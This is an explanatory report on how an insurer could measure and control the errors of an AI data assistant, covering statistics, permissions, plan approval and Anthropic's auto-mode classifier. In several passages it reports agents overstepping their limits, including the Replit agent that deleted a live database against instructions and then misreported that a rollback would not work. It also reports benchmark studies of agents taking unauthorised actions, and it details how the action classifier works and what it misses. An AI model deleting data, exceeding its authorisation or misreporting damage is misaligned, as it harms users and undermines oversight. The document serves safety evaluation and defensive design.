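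All these results come from 191 tasks and one set of software for each benchmark, so another company's agent could behave quite differently. Real work differs from the tests even more. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 collections of agent tests and found them concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US jobs. Only 1.4% of the examples involved management and 0.3% legal work.

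### Shorter tasks for higher success rates

If an agent isn't reliable enough, the insurer can give it shorter tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, measures how much shorter they need to be. It times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

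The 80% horizon is much shorter. To see what that implies, suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through these two points, gives the following:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours |
| 80% | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 35 seconds |

Raising the required success rate from 80% to 99% shortens the task far more than raising it from 50% to 80%. The bottom rows depend on the exact shape of the curve, so they are only a rough guide. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But it expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as those at 50% and 80%.

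The horizons are growing fast. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He doesn't give the success rate, but METR's headline figures are usually for 50%. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that such a low bar doesn't address reliability at all, and he is right for the insurer's purposes.

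The estimates for the strongest models are also very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. Before the November update, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable because its tasks were not hard enough. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some of these required models to design new tests of AI models, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

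An insurer has two more reasons to expect shorter horizons than METR's. First, Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes that very few of the original tasks punished a single mistake, so an agent could usually try again, which it can't do after emailing eleven offices. Second, real work is messier than a test. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal OpenAI data in which the 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest.

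The insurer could draw its own curve by comparing the agent's success rates on five-minute, twenty-minute and two-hour requests. Its analysts already answer the requests that the assistant can't, so it can record how long each one takes them and have the agent attempt the same requests without sending anything. A request for the same figure for 100 branches should count as 100 short tasks, as METR recommends. Even if the agent is likely to get each figure right, the chance that it gets all 100 right can be low.

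## What error rate and how much evidence justify wider permission

After an insurer measures its assistant's error rate, it has to decide whether the rate is low enough to justify wider permission. That depends on how much harm a wrong figure does compared with the benefit of a right one.

### The break-even error rate

Let V be the value of a right answer, L the cost of a silent error, and e the share of delivered answers that are silently wrong. A refusal counts as zero, and so does a visible failure, because in both cases the manager goes to an analyst as before. The average delivered answer is then worth

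(1 − e)V − eL

Letting the model compose pays when this is above zero, which means

e < V / (V + L)

Suppose a right answer saves an analyst 20 minutes. If a wrong one costs 20 times as much, or nearly seven hours of work to trace and correct, the error rate must be below 1/21, or 4.8%. The limit changes a great deal with the use of the figure:

| Use of the figure | Cost of a silent error | Error rate must be below |
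|---|---|---|
| A rough sense of the quarter | 1 hour (3V) | 25% |
| A report to the regional offices | 6 hours 40 minutes (20V) | 4.8% |
| A filing with the regulator | 100 hours (300V) | 0.33% |

An assistant that gets 24 of 30 new questions right has an error rate of 20%, which is low enough for the first use but far too high for the other two.

The same sum can compare two assistants. In the earlier example of 200 questions, assistant A gave 156 right answers and 30 silent errors, and assistant B gave 144 right answers and 12 silent errors. A has a positive net value if an error costs less than 5.2V, and B does if an error costs less than 12V. B is the better choice whenever an error costs more than two-thirds of V, which is nearly always the case.

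The rule compares composing a query with refusing to answer, so it applies only to questions that the approved options can't answer. When one of the twelve reports already gives the figure, composing a query is better only if it leads to wrong answers less often than choosing from the reports does.

### Adding a check

A check, such as an analyst who reads each query, raises the error rate that the insurer can accept. Suppose it catches a share d of the errors and costs h for every action, and a caught error is worth nothing, like a refusal. The average is now (1 − e)V − e(1 − d)L − h, so composing pays when

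e < (V − h) / (V + (1 − d)L)

Suppose again that L = 20V and that a check takes two minutes, or a tenth of V. A check that catches half of the errors raises the limit from 4.8% to 8.2%, and one that catches 90% raises it to 30%. The insurer should therefore measure what share of errors its reviewers catch before it relies on them.

A check can also cost more than it saves. It prevents losses of e × d × L per action, so the two-minute check that catches half the errors is worthwhile only if more than 1% of answers are wrong. It may also block right answers. If it blocks one in ten of them, the 8.2% limit falls to 7.3%.

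### Losses that the rule cannot handle

Some losses can't be sensibly measured in money. If a composed query shows a customer's medical report to the wrong employee, the insurer can estimate the fine but not the harm to the customer. Making such an action impossible is better than trying to estimate its cost.

The rule also fails for very rare but ruinous errors, because it uses averages. Suppose a right answer is worth €10, and one composed action in 20 million causes a loss of €100 million. The average loss is €5 per action, so composing appears worthwhile. But an insurer that runs a million actions a year faces a 5% chance each year of a loss it may not survive, even with the savings from all its other actions.

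Agents have already caused far larger losses than an ordinary wrong figure would. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A company that had set L from typical mistakes would not have accounted for a loss this large.

Even ordinary errors can do more harm than they seem to. If staff save a faulty query and rerun it every month, a single mistake keeps producing wrong figures until someone notices, and L should cover all of those figures.

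### How many error-free trials

The insurer never knows e itself, only how many errors it saw in a test. Suppose it tries the assistant on n questions and finds no errors. If the questions are independent of one another, the probability of such a clean run follows the same formula as for the steps of a task:

(1 − e)^n

The usual standard is to ask for so many questions that a clean run would have a probability of 5% or less if the true rate were as high as the limit. This gives

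n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a limit of 5%, the result is 58.4, so the insurer needs 59 questions without an error. It then has a 95% upper bound of 5%. The last column below assumes that staff ask 30 questions a week that no report covers.

| Error rate to rule out | Break-even cost of an error | Error-free trials | Time at 30 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19V | 59 | 2 weeks |
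| 1% | 99V | 299 | 10 weeks |
| 0.1% | 999V | 2,995 | almost 2 years |
| 0.001% | 99,999V | 299,572 | about 190 years |

A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same numbers. After n trials without an error, the upper bound is about 3/n. Drug regulators use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the absence of a side effect in a trial does not mean the drug cannot cause it.

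The 95% confidence level is a convention, and an insurer can choose another. At 99%, it would need 90 clean answers instead of 59 to rule out an error rate of 5%. The car industry sometimes uses only 50% for vehicle parts, according to Kalra and Paddock's work on self-driving cars, discussed below, and at that level 14 clean answers would be enough. I think that's too weak for a wider permission, since an assistant with a 5% error rate would pass about half the time.

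A clean run is also a harsh requirement for a good assistant. If the true error rate is 1%, well below the 5% limit, the assistant still has only a 55% chance of answering 59 questions without a mistake. A longer test can allow a few errors and remain just as strict towards bad assistants:

| Errors allowed | Questions needed | Chance that an assistant with a 1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
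| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

In every row, an assistant with a true error rate of 5% has at most a 5% chance of passing. The insurer has to pick its row before the test begins.

All of this assumes that the reference answers are right. If 2% of them are wrong, a perfect assistant will appear to make about six errors in 299 questions. To show that the assistant's error rate is below 1%, the insurer needs reference answers with an error rate well below 1%, or an expert to recheck every apparent error.

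### Why testing cannot rule out rare disasters

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to safety*, where Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are reliable. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock put this rate into the same formula and found that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years.

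That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test drives alone cannot establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries, and that developers also need other methods, though they expect some uncertainty to remain even with those.

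Measuring the error rate gets harder as the system improves, because failures become too rare to count. Aviation has the same difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and demonstrating this from flight hours alone would take about three billion hours without such an error.

The insurer can measure within weeks how often the assistant gets totals wrong. But it cannot show by testing that the assistant would send medical records to a stranger less than once in 100,000 actions, so it has to prevent that by limiting what the assistant can reach.

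### An interval around the observed rate

Most tests produce a few errors, and the insurer then wants to know which true error rates would fit the result. The textbook formula takes the observed share p and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This formula works badly when errors are few. With no errors, p and the width of the interval are both zero, so 20 right answers in a row would imply that the assistant never errs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on 80,000 simulated tests with between 3 and 100 questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse.

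Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval consists of every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising. For each candidate rate, it takes the standard error that this rate would produce and keeps the candidate if the observed share is within 1.96 of those standard errors. The two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

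with z = 1.96. The middle of the interval is what the insurer would get by adding about two errors and two right answers to its results, so it can never be exactly zero.

Assistant B delivered 156 figures, of which 12 were wrong, an error rate of 7.7% with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 13.0%. If a silent error does less than about 7V of harm, B is good enough even at the upper end of that interval. Above about 21V, B is too error-prone even at the lower end. For values in between, 200 questions are too few to decide.

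Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the textbook formula for confidence intervals, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it is fine with thousands of questions. But when the error rate is low, the number of errors matters more than the number of questions. With three errors in 1,000 questions, the lower end of the textbook interval is below zero, which is impossible for an error rate. The Wilson interval avoids this problem and is almost as easy to compute, so the insurer may as well always use it.

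Narrowing the interval takes many test questions. Kalra and Paddock's method implies that estimating a failure rate to within a fifth of its true value requires about 96 observed failures, whatever the rate is. An assistant that errs on 5% of questions would have to answer about 1,900 of them.

### Twenty runs of one question

Asking the same questions repeatedly is the quickest way to get a large sample, but it adds much less evidence than it appears to, because the assistant tends to repeat its mistakes.

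How much the repeats add depends on the intraclass correlation, here r. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes two reasons why an agent's results vary: some tasks are harder than others, and the agent behaves differently from one run to the next. The correlation r is the share of the variation that comes from differences between tasks. If the agent always succeeds on some questions and always fails on the others, r is 1. If every run is like a fresh coin toss, r is 0. With m runs of each question, the sample shrinks by a factor of

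1 + (m − 1)r

The dbt Labs test had 11 insurance questions with 20 runs each. If r is 0.9, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.9 = 18.1, and the 220 runs count as about 12 independent ones.

| Correlation r | What 220 runs on 11 questions count as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 220 |
| 0.2 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 12 |
| 1 | 11 |

More runs of each question would hardly help, because the effective sample approaches a limit as m grows. That limit is the number of questions divided by r, which is 12.2 here.

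A correlation of 0.9 is plausible but not certain. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The study measured ratings rather than queries, and an agent that takes many steps may vary more. These correlations are much higher than those among students taught in the same class or hospital, which typically lie between 0.01 and 0.10, according to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*.

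Bodo's system got all 220 attempts right. If those attempts were independent, the upper bound on its error rate would be 1.4%. But they covered only 11 questions, and counting each question once raises the upper bound to 24%. Even that figure assumes that the 11 questions are a random sample of what staff ask, which they are not.

Different questions can also overlap. Ten rewordings of one request, or ten questions that all need the same difficult link between tables, tend to fail together. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage made the standard error about three times as large, so the test gave only as much evidence as about 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, the standard error grew by just 10%.

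Repeats still help show whether an agent is erratic or predictable. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends a pilot with two or three runs per question to estimate the correlation, and warns against treating each run as a separate question. The insurer should calculate r for silent errors alone, since a crash caused by a slow server is less likely to repeat. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) similarly calculates the correlation both for all runs and for only those in which the agent made a genuine attempt.

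In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from zero to one across the questions. Running each question twice instead of once then cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and running it six times cuts it by five-ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. The r in that example is only one-third. At an r of 0.9, repeats can remove at most a tenth of the variance.

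*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates intervals for repeated and grouped questions. But with only a handful of questions, the standard corrections also fail. Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave correct intervals at every sample size they tried. A simpler and more cautious approach is to count each question once, as a failure if any of its runs fails.

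### Looking at the results after every batch

A team that wants to launch will be tempted to check the results after each batch and stop as soon as they look good enough. Doing so makes a bad assistant more likely to pass, because each check gives it another chance.

Suppose the insurer goes through the table of allowed errors row by row. It passes the assistant if the first 59 answers contain no error. Otherwise it continues to 93 answers and passes the assistant if there is only one error, and so on at 124, 153 and 181. An assistant with a true error rate of 5% has at most a 5% chance of passing at any single row, but about a 12% chance of passing at one of the five. If the insurer set no limit on the number of answers, such an assistant would eventually pass.

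A sequential test solves this by setting a stricter standard that remains valid however often anyone looks. One version compares two possibilities, a good assistant that errs 1% of the time and a bad one that errs 5% of the time:

1. The score starts at 1.
2. Each right answer multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, because a good assistant is slightly more likely to get a question right.
3. Each error multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, because a good assistant is five times less likely to make one.
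4. The assistant passes if the score reaches 20 and fails if it drops to 1/20.

An assistant that errs 5% of the time or more has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. One that makes no errors passes after 73 questions, and each error raises the number of right answers needed by about 39. Two errors among the first seven questions end the test. The insurer can look at the results at any time, but a faultless assistant must answer 14 more questions than in the single test of 59. That seems worthwhile, since people will look at the results anyway.

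No test of this kind allows for repairs along the way. If the team changes the prompt after an error, it has to reset the score to 1 and use questions it has not yet seen.

### Answering only when confident

An assistant that makes too many errors overall may still be accurate enough on some questions. The insurer can let it answer when its confidence is high and send the rest to an analyst. In principle, the break-even rule then applies to each question separately. With L = 20V, the assistant should answer only if it has more than a 95.2% chance of being right.

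In practice, an agent's stated confidence is not accurate enough for this, so the insurer has to find the threshold by testing. Suppose it tries an assistant on 200 questions and asks for a confidence score from 0 to 100 each time:

| Assistant answers | Answers | Silent errors | Error rate | Net value if L = 5V | Net value if L = 20V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 200 | 30 | 15% | 20V | −430V |
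| At 80 or above | 140 | 12 | 8.6% | 68V | −112V |
| At 95 or above | 80 | 3 | 3.8% | 62V | 17V |

The middle threshold is best when errors do little harm. When they do serious harm, only the strictest threshold brings any benefit, and analysts still handle 120 of the 200 questions themselves.

This hypothetical assistant has a discrimination of 0.73, so it is about as good at recognising its mistakes as the best agents in Princeton's reliability tracker. An assistant that was worse at this would have to refuse even more questions to reach the same error rate.

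The 3.8% error rate is also based on only three errors. Its Wilson interval runs from 1.3% to 10.5%, so the true rate could be twice the 4.8% limit. The estimate is probably too low if the insurer tried many thresholds and kept the one that looked best. The insurer should check the chosen threshold on new questions.

Conformal risk control is a method that allows for this choice. The insurer first decides what share of all questions may end in a silent error, say 5%. It then lowers the confidence threshold as far as it can while

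(silent errors + 1) / (questions + 1) ≤ 5%

With 200 test questions, the threshold can be lowered until it lets through nine silent errors. The limit is nine rather than ten, which would be 5% of 200, to make up for having chosen the threshold on the same questions. If new questions come from the same source as the test questions, on average no more than 5% of them will end in a silent error.

However, this promise holds only on average over many possible test sets, so the error rate the insurer gets using its own test set may be higher. The promise also limits errors as a share of all questions, including refused ones, whereas the break-even rule depends on their share of delivered answers. At the strictest threshold above, silent errors are 1.5% of all questions but 3.8% of delivered answers.

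### When old evidence expires

An error rate applies only to the model, prompt, definitions and database that were tested, and to the questions staff were asking at the time. If any of these changes, the old rate is a guess at the new system's error rate.

A change that improves accuracy on average can still make some correct answers wrong. In Cube's test, the document of definitions helped Claude Opus 4.7 overall, but the model got five questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it. If the insurer's staff relied on those five figures, they would now get wrong ones without warning. After a change, the insurer should therefore check which answers differ as well as the new average.

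Running the old and new versions on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because a hard question is usually hard for both. Miller calculates that this cuts the variance of the difference by a third in a typical case. Even so, detecting a difference of three percentage points four times out of five takes about 1,000 questions. With 198 questions and one answer per question from each version, the smallest difference a test would reliably detect is 13 points. Ten answers per question from each version lower that to 7.5 points. An insurer with 200 test questions could easily miss a rise in the error rate from 3% to 8%, which would make a profitable permission lose money.

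Some changes happen without the insurer's knowledge. A provider may change how it runs a model without renaming it, and *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* lists such drift among the things its experiment could not rule out. The database also changes, and a new product code or a second claims system after a merger can break a query that was right for years.

Managers will also try harder questions once the assistant handles simple totals well, so its error rate can rise even if nobody has changed the software. An analyst who checks ten randomly chosen answers a week will have a fresh sample of 60 after six weeks. If all 60 are right, that is just enough to rule out an error rate of 5% or more.

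## What checks a composed action before it takes effect

An analyst who samples ten answers a week finds mistakes after staff have received them. That is soon enough for a rough total, which the insurer can correct the next day, but too late for deleted records or an email to eleven offices. Those actions need a check after the model writes them and before software carries them out. The insurer can limit what the software will do, ask a person to approve the action, or have a second model review it.

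### Limits that need no judgement

The firmest limit is the read-only database account. In most databases, a new account can read no tables until an administrator grants it rights, so this line gives the assistant two tables and nothing else:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON claims, claim_payments TO assistant;
```

The database then rejects a request for medical reports, so nobody has to judge whether the request is reasonable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving an agent no more of its user's rights than the task requires.

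A query from a read-only account can still overload the database or copy out a whole table. The harness can cancel any query that runs for more than 30 seconds and refuse any result longer than 1,000 rows. The insurer needs the time limit as well as the row limit, because a query that adds up every payment since 1990 may read 50 million rows but return only one. Some cloud databases charge for the data a query reads and can estimate the amount beforehand, so the harness can also refuse an expensive query before running it.

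When a result exceeds the row limit, the harness should return an error instead of the first 1,000 rows. Otherwise, the model may add up the shortened list and get a plausible but wrong total, with no error message to reveal the mistake.

Actions that change records call for a dry run. Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to close all pet insurance claims with no activity for a year, and expects about 40. The model writes the update but forgets to restrict it to pet insurance. The harness can try the update inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes permanent only on a separate command:

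```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE claims
SET status = 'closed'
WHERE last_activity < '2025-11-01';
-- result: 4,212 rows changed
ROLLBACK;
```

The last line restores every row. The harness compares 4,212 with a limit, such as 100, and blocks the update. If the count had been 38, the harness could have shown the clerk the 38 claims and, after her approval, run the update again with `COMMIT` in place of `ROLLBACK`. She should see the list as well as the count, because the count doesn't show whether they are the right claims. After a commit, the insurer may need a backup to restore the old records.

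Programs in a general-purpose language need a sandbox because they can open files and contact other computers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider sandboxing less urgent for SQL, which can do less and runs in a database with its own access controls. They also suggest replacing broad commands with narrow ones. For example, a standard file-search command can also run code on the files it finds, so they would replace it with a tool that only searches.

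### The Replit deletion

The Replit agent deleted the live database in July 2025 during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change. It also had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reports that Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur trying out the agent, lost records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The command worked because the freeze and the demand for approval were only instructions, and the agent still had permission to access the live database. Replit then changed that permission. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and that the company had begun separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically". An agent that can log in only to the development copy cannot delete the live records, even if it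 misreads or ignores its instructions.

Lemkin recovered his data with a rollback, although the agent had told him that a rollback would not work. The Stack quotes Masad on Replit's backups and one-click restore. An agent's report of the damage can be as wrong as any other text it produces, so the insurer should have a person check what is recoverable and should test its backups before it needs them.

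Such losses continued after Replit's fix. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes how the company PocketOS lost three months of customer data to an agent in nine seconds, which is too fast for anyone watching to step in.

Instructions help keep an agent within what the user has authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, harmless tasks that left room to exceed that authority. It did so in 17.1% of cases when the prompt didn't state the permitted scope, and never when it did. But an agent can ignore or misapply an instruction, and users rarely think to list everything that is off limits. In *DelegationBench* (2026), agents using four different models took actions that were harmless in themselves but unauthorised in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. Ordinary pressure to finish the job led to more of these actions than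 planted instructions did.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared a written rules file with software that refuses forbidden requests. The software refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. With a neutral rules file and without the software, agents took forbidden actions in 4 of 60 runs. These counts are small, with an interval of about 3% to 16% for the second, and the result was inconclusive under the study's preset criteria. In one step the software refused the same agent seven times, so the insurer should read its log of refusals to find where an agent keeps attempting forbidden actions.

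The insurer can both instruct the assistant not to access medical reports and withhold the database permission it would need to do so. The instruction reduces pointless attempts, and the missing permission blocks any that the assistant still makes.

### Approving every step

Permissions work poorly when the same action is right in one case and wrong in another. The assistant must be able to email the regional offices, but it must not send them a wrong total. The obvious solution is to have a person approve each action.

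In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%.

If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved.

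Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If a silent error does 20 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the break-even rule allows an error rate of 4.8% without review. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors raises that limit to 5.5%, and one who catches 5% raises it to 5.0%, even if the review costs nothing. These results are only illustrations, because checking a figure is a different task from spotting a dangerous command, but a tired reviewer evidently adds very little protection.

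The study probably understates how well people perform. The testers had no project of their own at risk in the test environment, whereas a claims manager sends an email under her own name. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because everyone worked in it.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off the check. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all prompts disabled, and by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands permanently. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that people without technical training can't judge many of the commands they would have to approve.

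### Approving the plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single commands. Plans come up less often and describe in ordinary language what the agent is about to do, so people may actually read them.

However, a developer may reject a plan because she prefers another design, not because she has noticed a danger. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who described planning as a negotiation in which they asked the agent why it wanted two components or suggested a different approach. Anthropic's study did not put a dangerous step into a plan, so the 39% doesn't measure how many such steps people would notice.

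*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found in a preliminary experiment that explanations helped people judge whether a plan was correct, while letting the model refine its plan tended to raise their trust without improving their judgment. A manager who has sent a plan back for revision should read the second version as critically as the first.

The agent must also carry out the plan that was approved, because an agent in an open loop can depart from its plan at any step. Most of the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews hardly watched their agents, and several treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. One said that he just looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between. This may have been harmless for them, since they mostly gave their agents small tasks and reviewed the resulting code. Twelve of the 17 developers worked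 at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so other workplaces may differ.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using agents as daily assistants, identifies another weak point. Its agent turned each step of the plan into one action, so if a step contained two, the agent could leave one out. "Check the total and email the offices" should therefore be two steps.

The insurer can deal with both problems by storing the approved plan and having software compare every tool call with it. For the quarterly summary, the manager might approve this:

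1. Total home claims paid from 1 July to 30 September 2026, by region, using the reviewed measure.
2. Compare each total with the previous quarter.
3. Write a summary of no more than 200 words.
4. Show the summary to the manager.
5. After her approval, send it once to the eleven addresses on the regional list.

If the agent tries to open another table or add a twelfth address, the harness stops it and prompts for approval. This is the plan-then-execute pattern with a person inspecting the plan. The fourth step is necessary because the text is written after the manager approves the plan and could still contain a wrong figure or a planted instruction.

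Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against skipping the approval for emails that stay inside the company, because an internal email can still do damage. For instance, it could be used to ask a colleague to approve something or ignore an alert.

Plan approval also takes less time than approving every call. Suppose staff send 100 requests a week and the agent makes 12 tool calls for each. Approving every call means 1,200 prompts a week. Even at five seconds each, which is hardly enough time to read a prompt, that takes 100 minutes. If only 15 of the requests involve sending or changing anything, approving those 15 plans at two minutes each takes half an hour. The other 85 can run without approval under the read-only account.

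### How auto mode reviews an action

Approving a plan works less well for tasks whose steps nobody can foresee, such as finding out why claims jumped. For long programming tasks of this kind, Anthropic built auto mode, in which a second model takes over most approvals. It is now Claude Code's default mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode divides actions into three tiers:

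| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and commands that the user has allowed by a narrow rule | They run without review |
| 2 | Edits to files inside the project | They run without review, since developers can inspect and reverse them later |
| 3 | Everything else, such as system commands, web requests and outside tools | A classifier decides |

The classifier is a language model that either allows an action or blocks it. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in early 2026. It works in two stages:

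1. The model gives a one-word verdict without any reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run at once.
2. If the verdict is to block, the model looks at the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives what the user wrote and the tool calls the agent made. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead to a bad decision, or the results of the tool calls, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. When it received only the tool calls, it caught the most, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

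If the agent acts on claim 4711 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found it in the database or made it up. A separate program scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text seems to contain planted instructions.

More than twenty default rules describe what to block, including destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. The classifier also decides whether the user authorised the action. It treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", a program running on a shared computer system. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode blocks such an action because the job could belong to someone else. An insurer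 would want the same block if a clerk asked the assistant to close "the Miller claim" and three claims matched that name.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to respect the boundary and look for a safer way. After a false alarm, the agent therefore usually needs only one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode hands the decisions back to the user, or ends the program if no user is present. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, three independent false alarms in a row would occur in about one of every 16 million sets of three actions. A streak of blocks almost always means that the agent is pursuing something it shouldn't or that the classifier keeps misclassifying the same request, and a person should review either case.

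### What the second stage gains and loses

A check of this kind has a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and a false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Anthropic measured the false-positive rate on 10,000 tool calls by its employees. It measured the false-negative rate on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far and on 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside.

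| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 810 of the first stage's 850 false alarms, but it also lets through about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught. This is probably worthwhile for a programmer whose agent runs hundreds of commands. The insurer could decide differently for outgoing email. If the assistant sent 30 emails a week and only the first stage reviewed them, with similar error rates, a person would have to check two or three harmless emails a week, but fewer bad ones would get through.

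The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only nine misses in 52 cases, which gives an interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had written as consent to the action.

Even a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The classifier blocks about eight of them and misses about two. It also blocks about 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks are mistakes. People who see mainly false alarms may start approving blocked actions by habit, which brings back the problem the classifier was meant to solve.

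### How good the evidence is

In the later tester study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. These are the results for the same 1,053 commands:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Asking them to review everything after the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

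The 89% figure does not show that the classifier had improved since early 2026, because the earlier rate of 83% has an interval of about 70% to 91% and came from a different test. The testers saw clearly dangerous commands, while the 52 earlier cases came from real work, where it is harder to tell what the user wanted. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, the 1,053 trials are much weaker evidence about the classifier than about the testers, just as twenty runs of one question are weak evidence about an assistant.

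Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if users need to approve less. The study probably favoured auto mode, because testers with nothing at stake had little reason to be careful and obvious dangers are the easiest for a classifier to catch. Still, these faults would have to be very large to reverse a gap of 75 percentage points. The result is convincing for people who click through dozens of prompts, but it doesn't show that auto mode is better than an analyst who carefully reads ten queries a week. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

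Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

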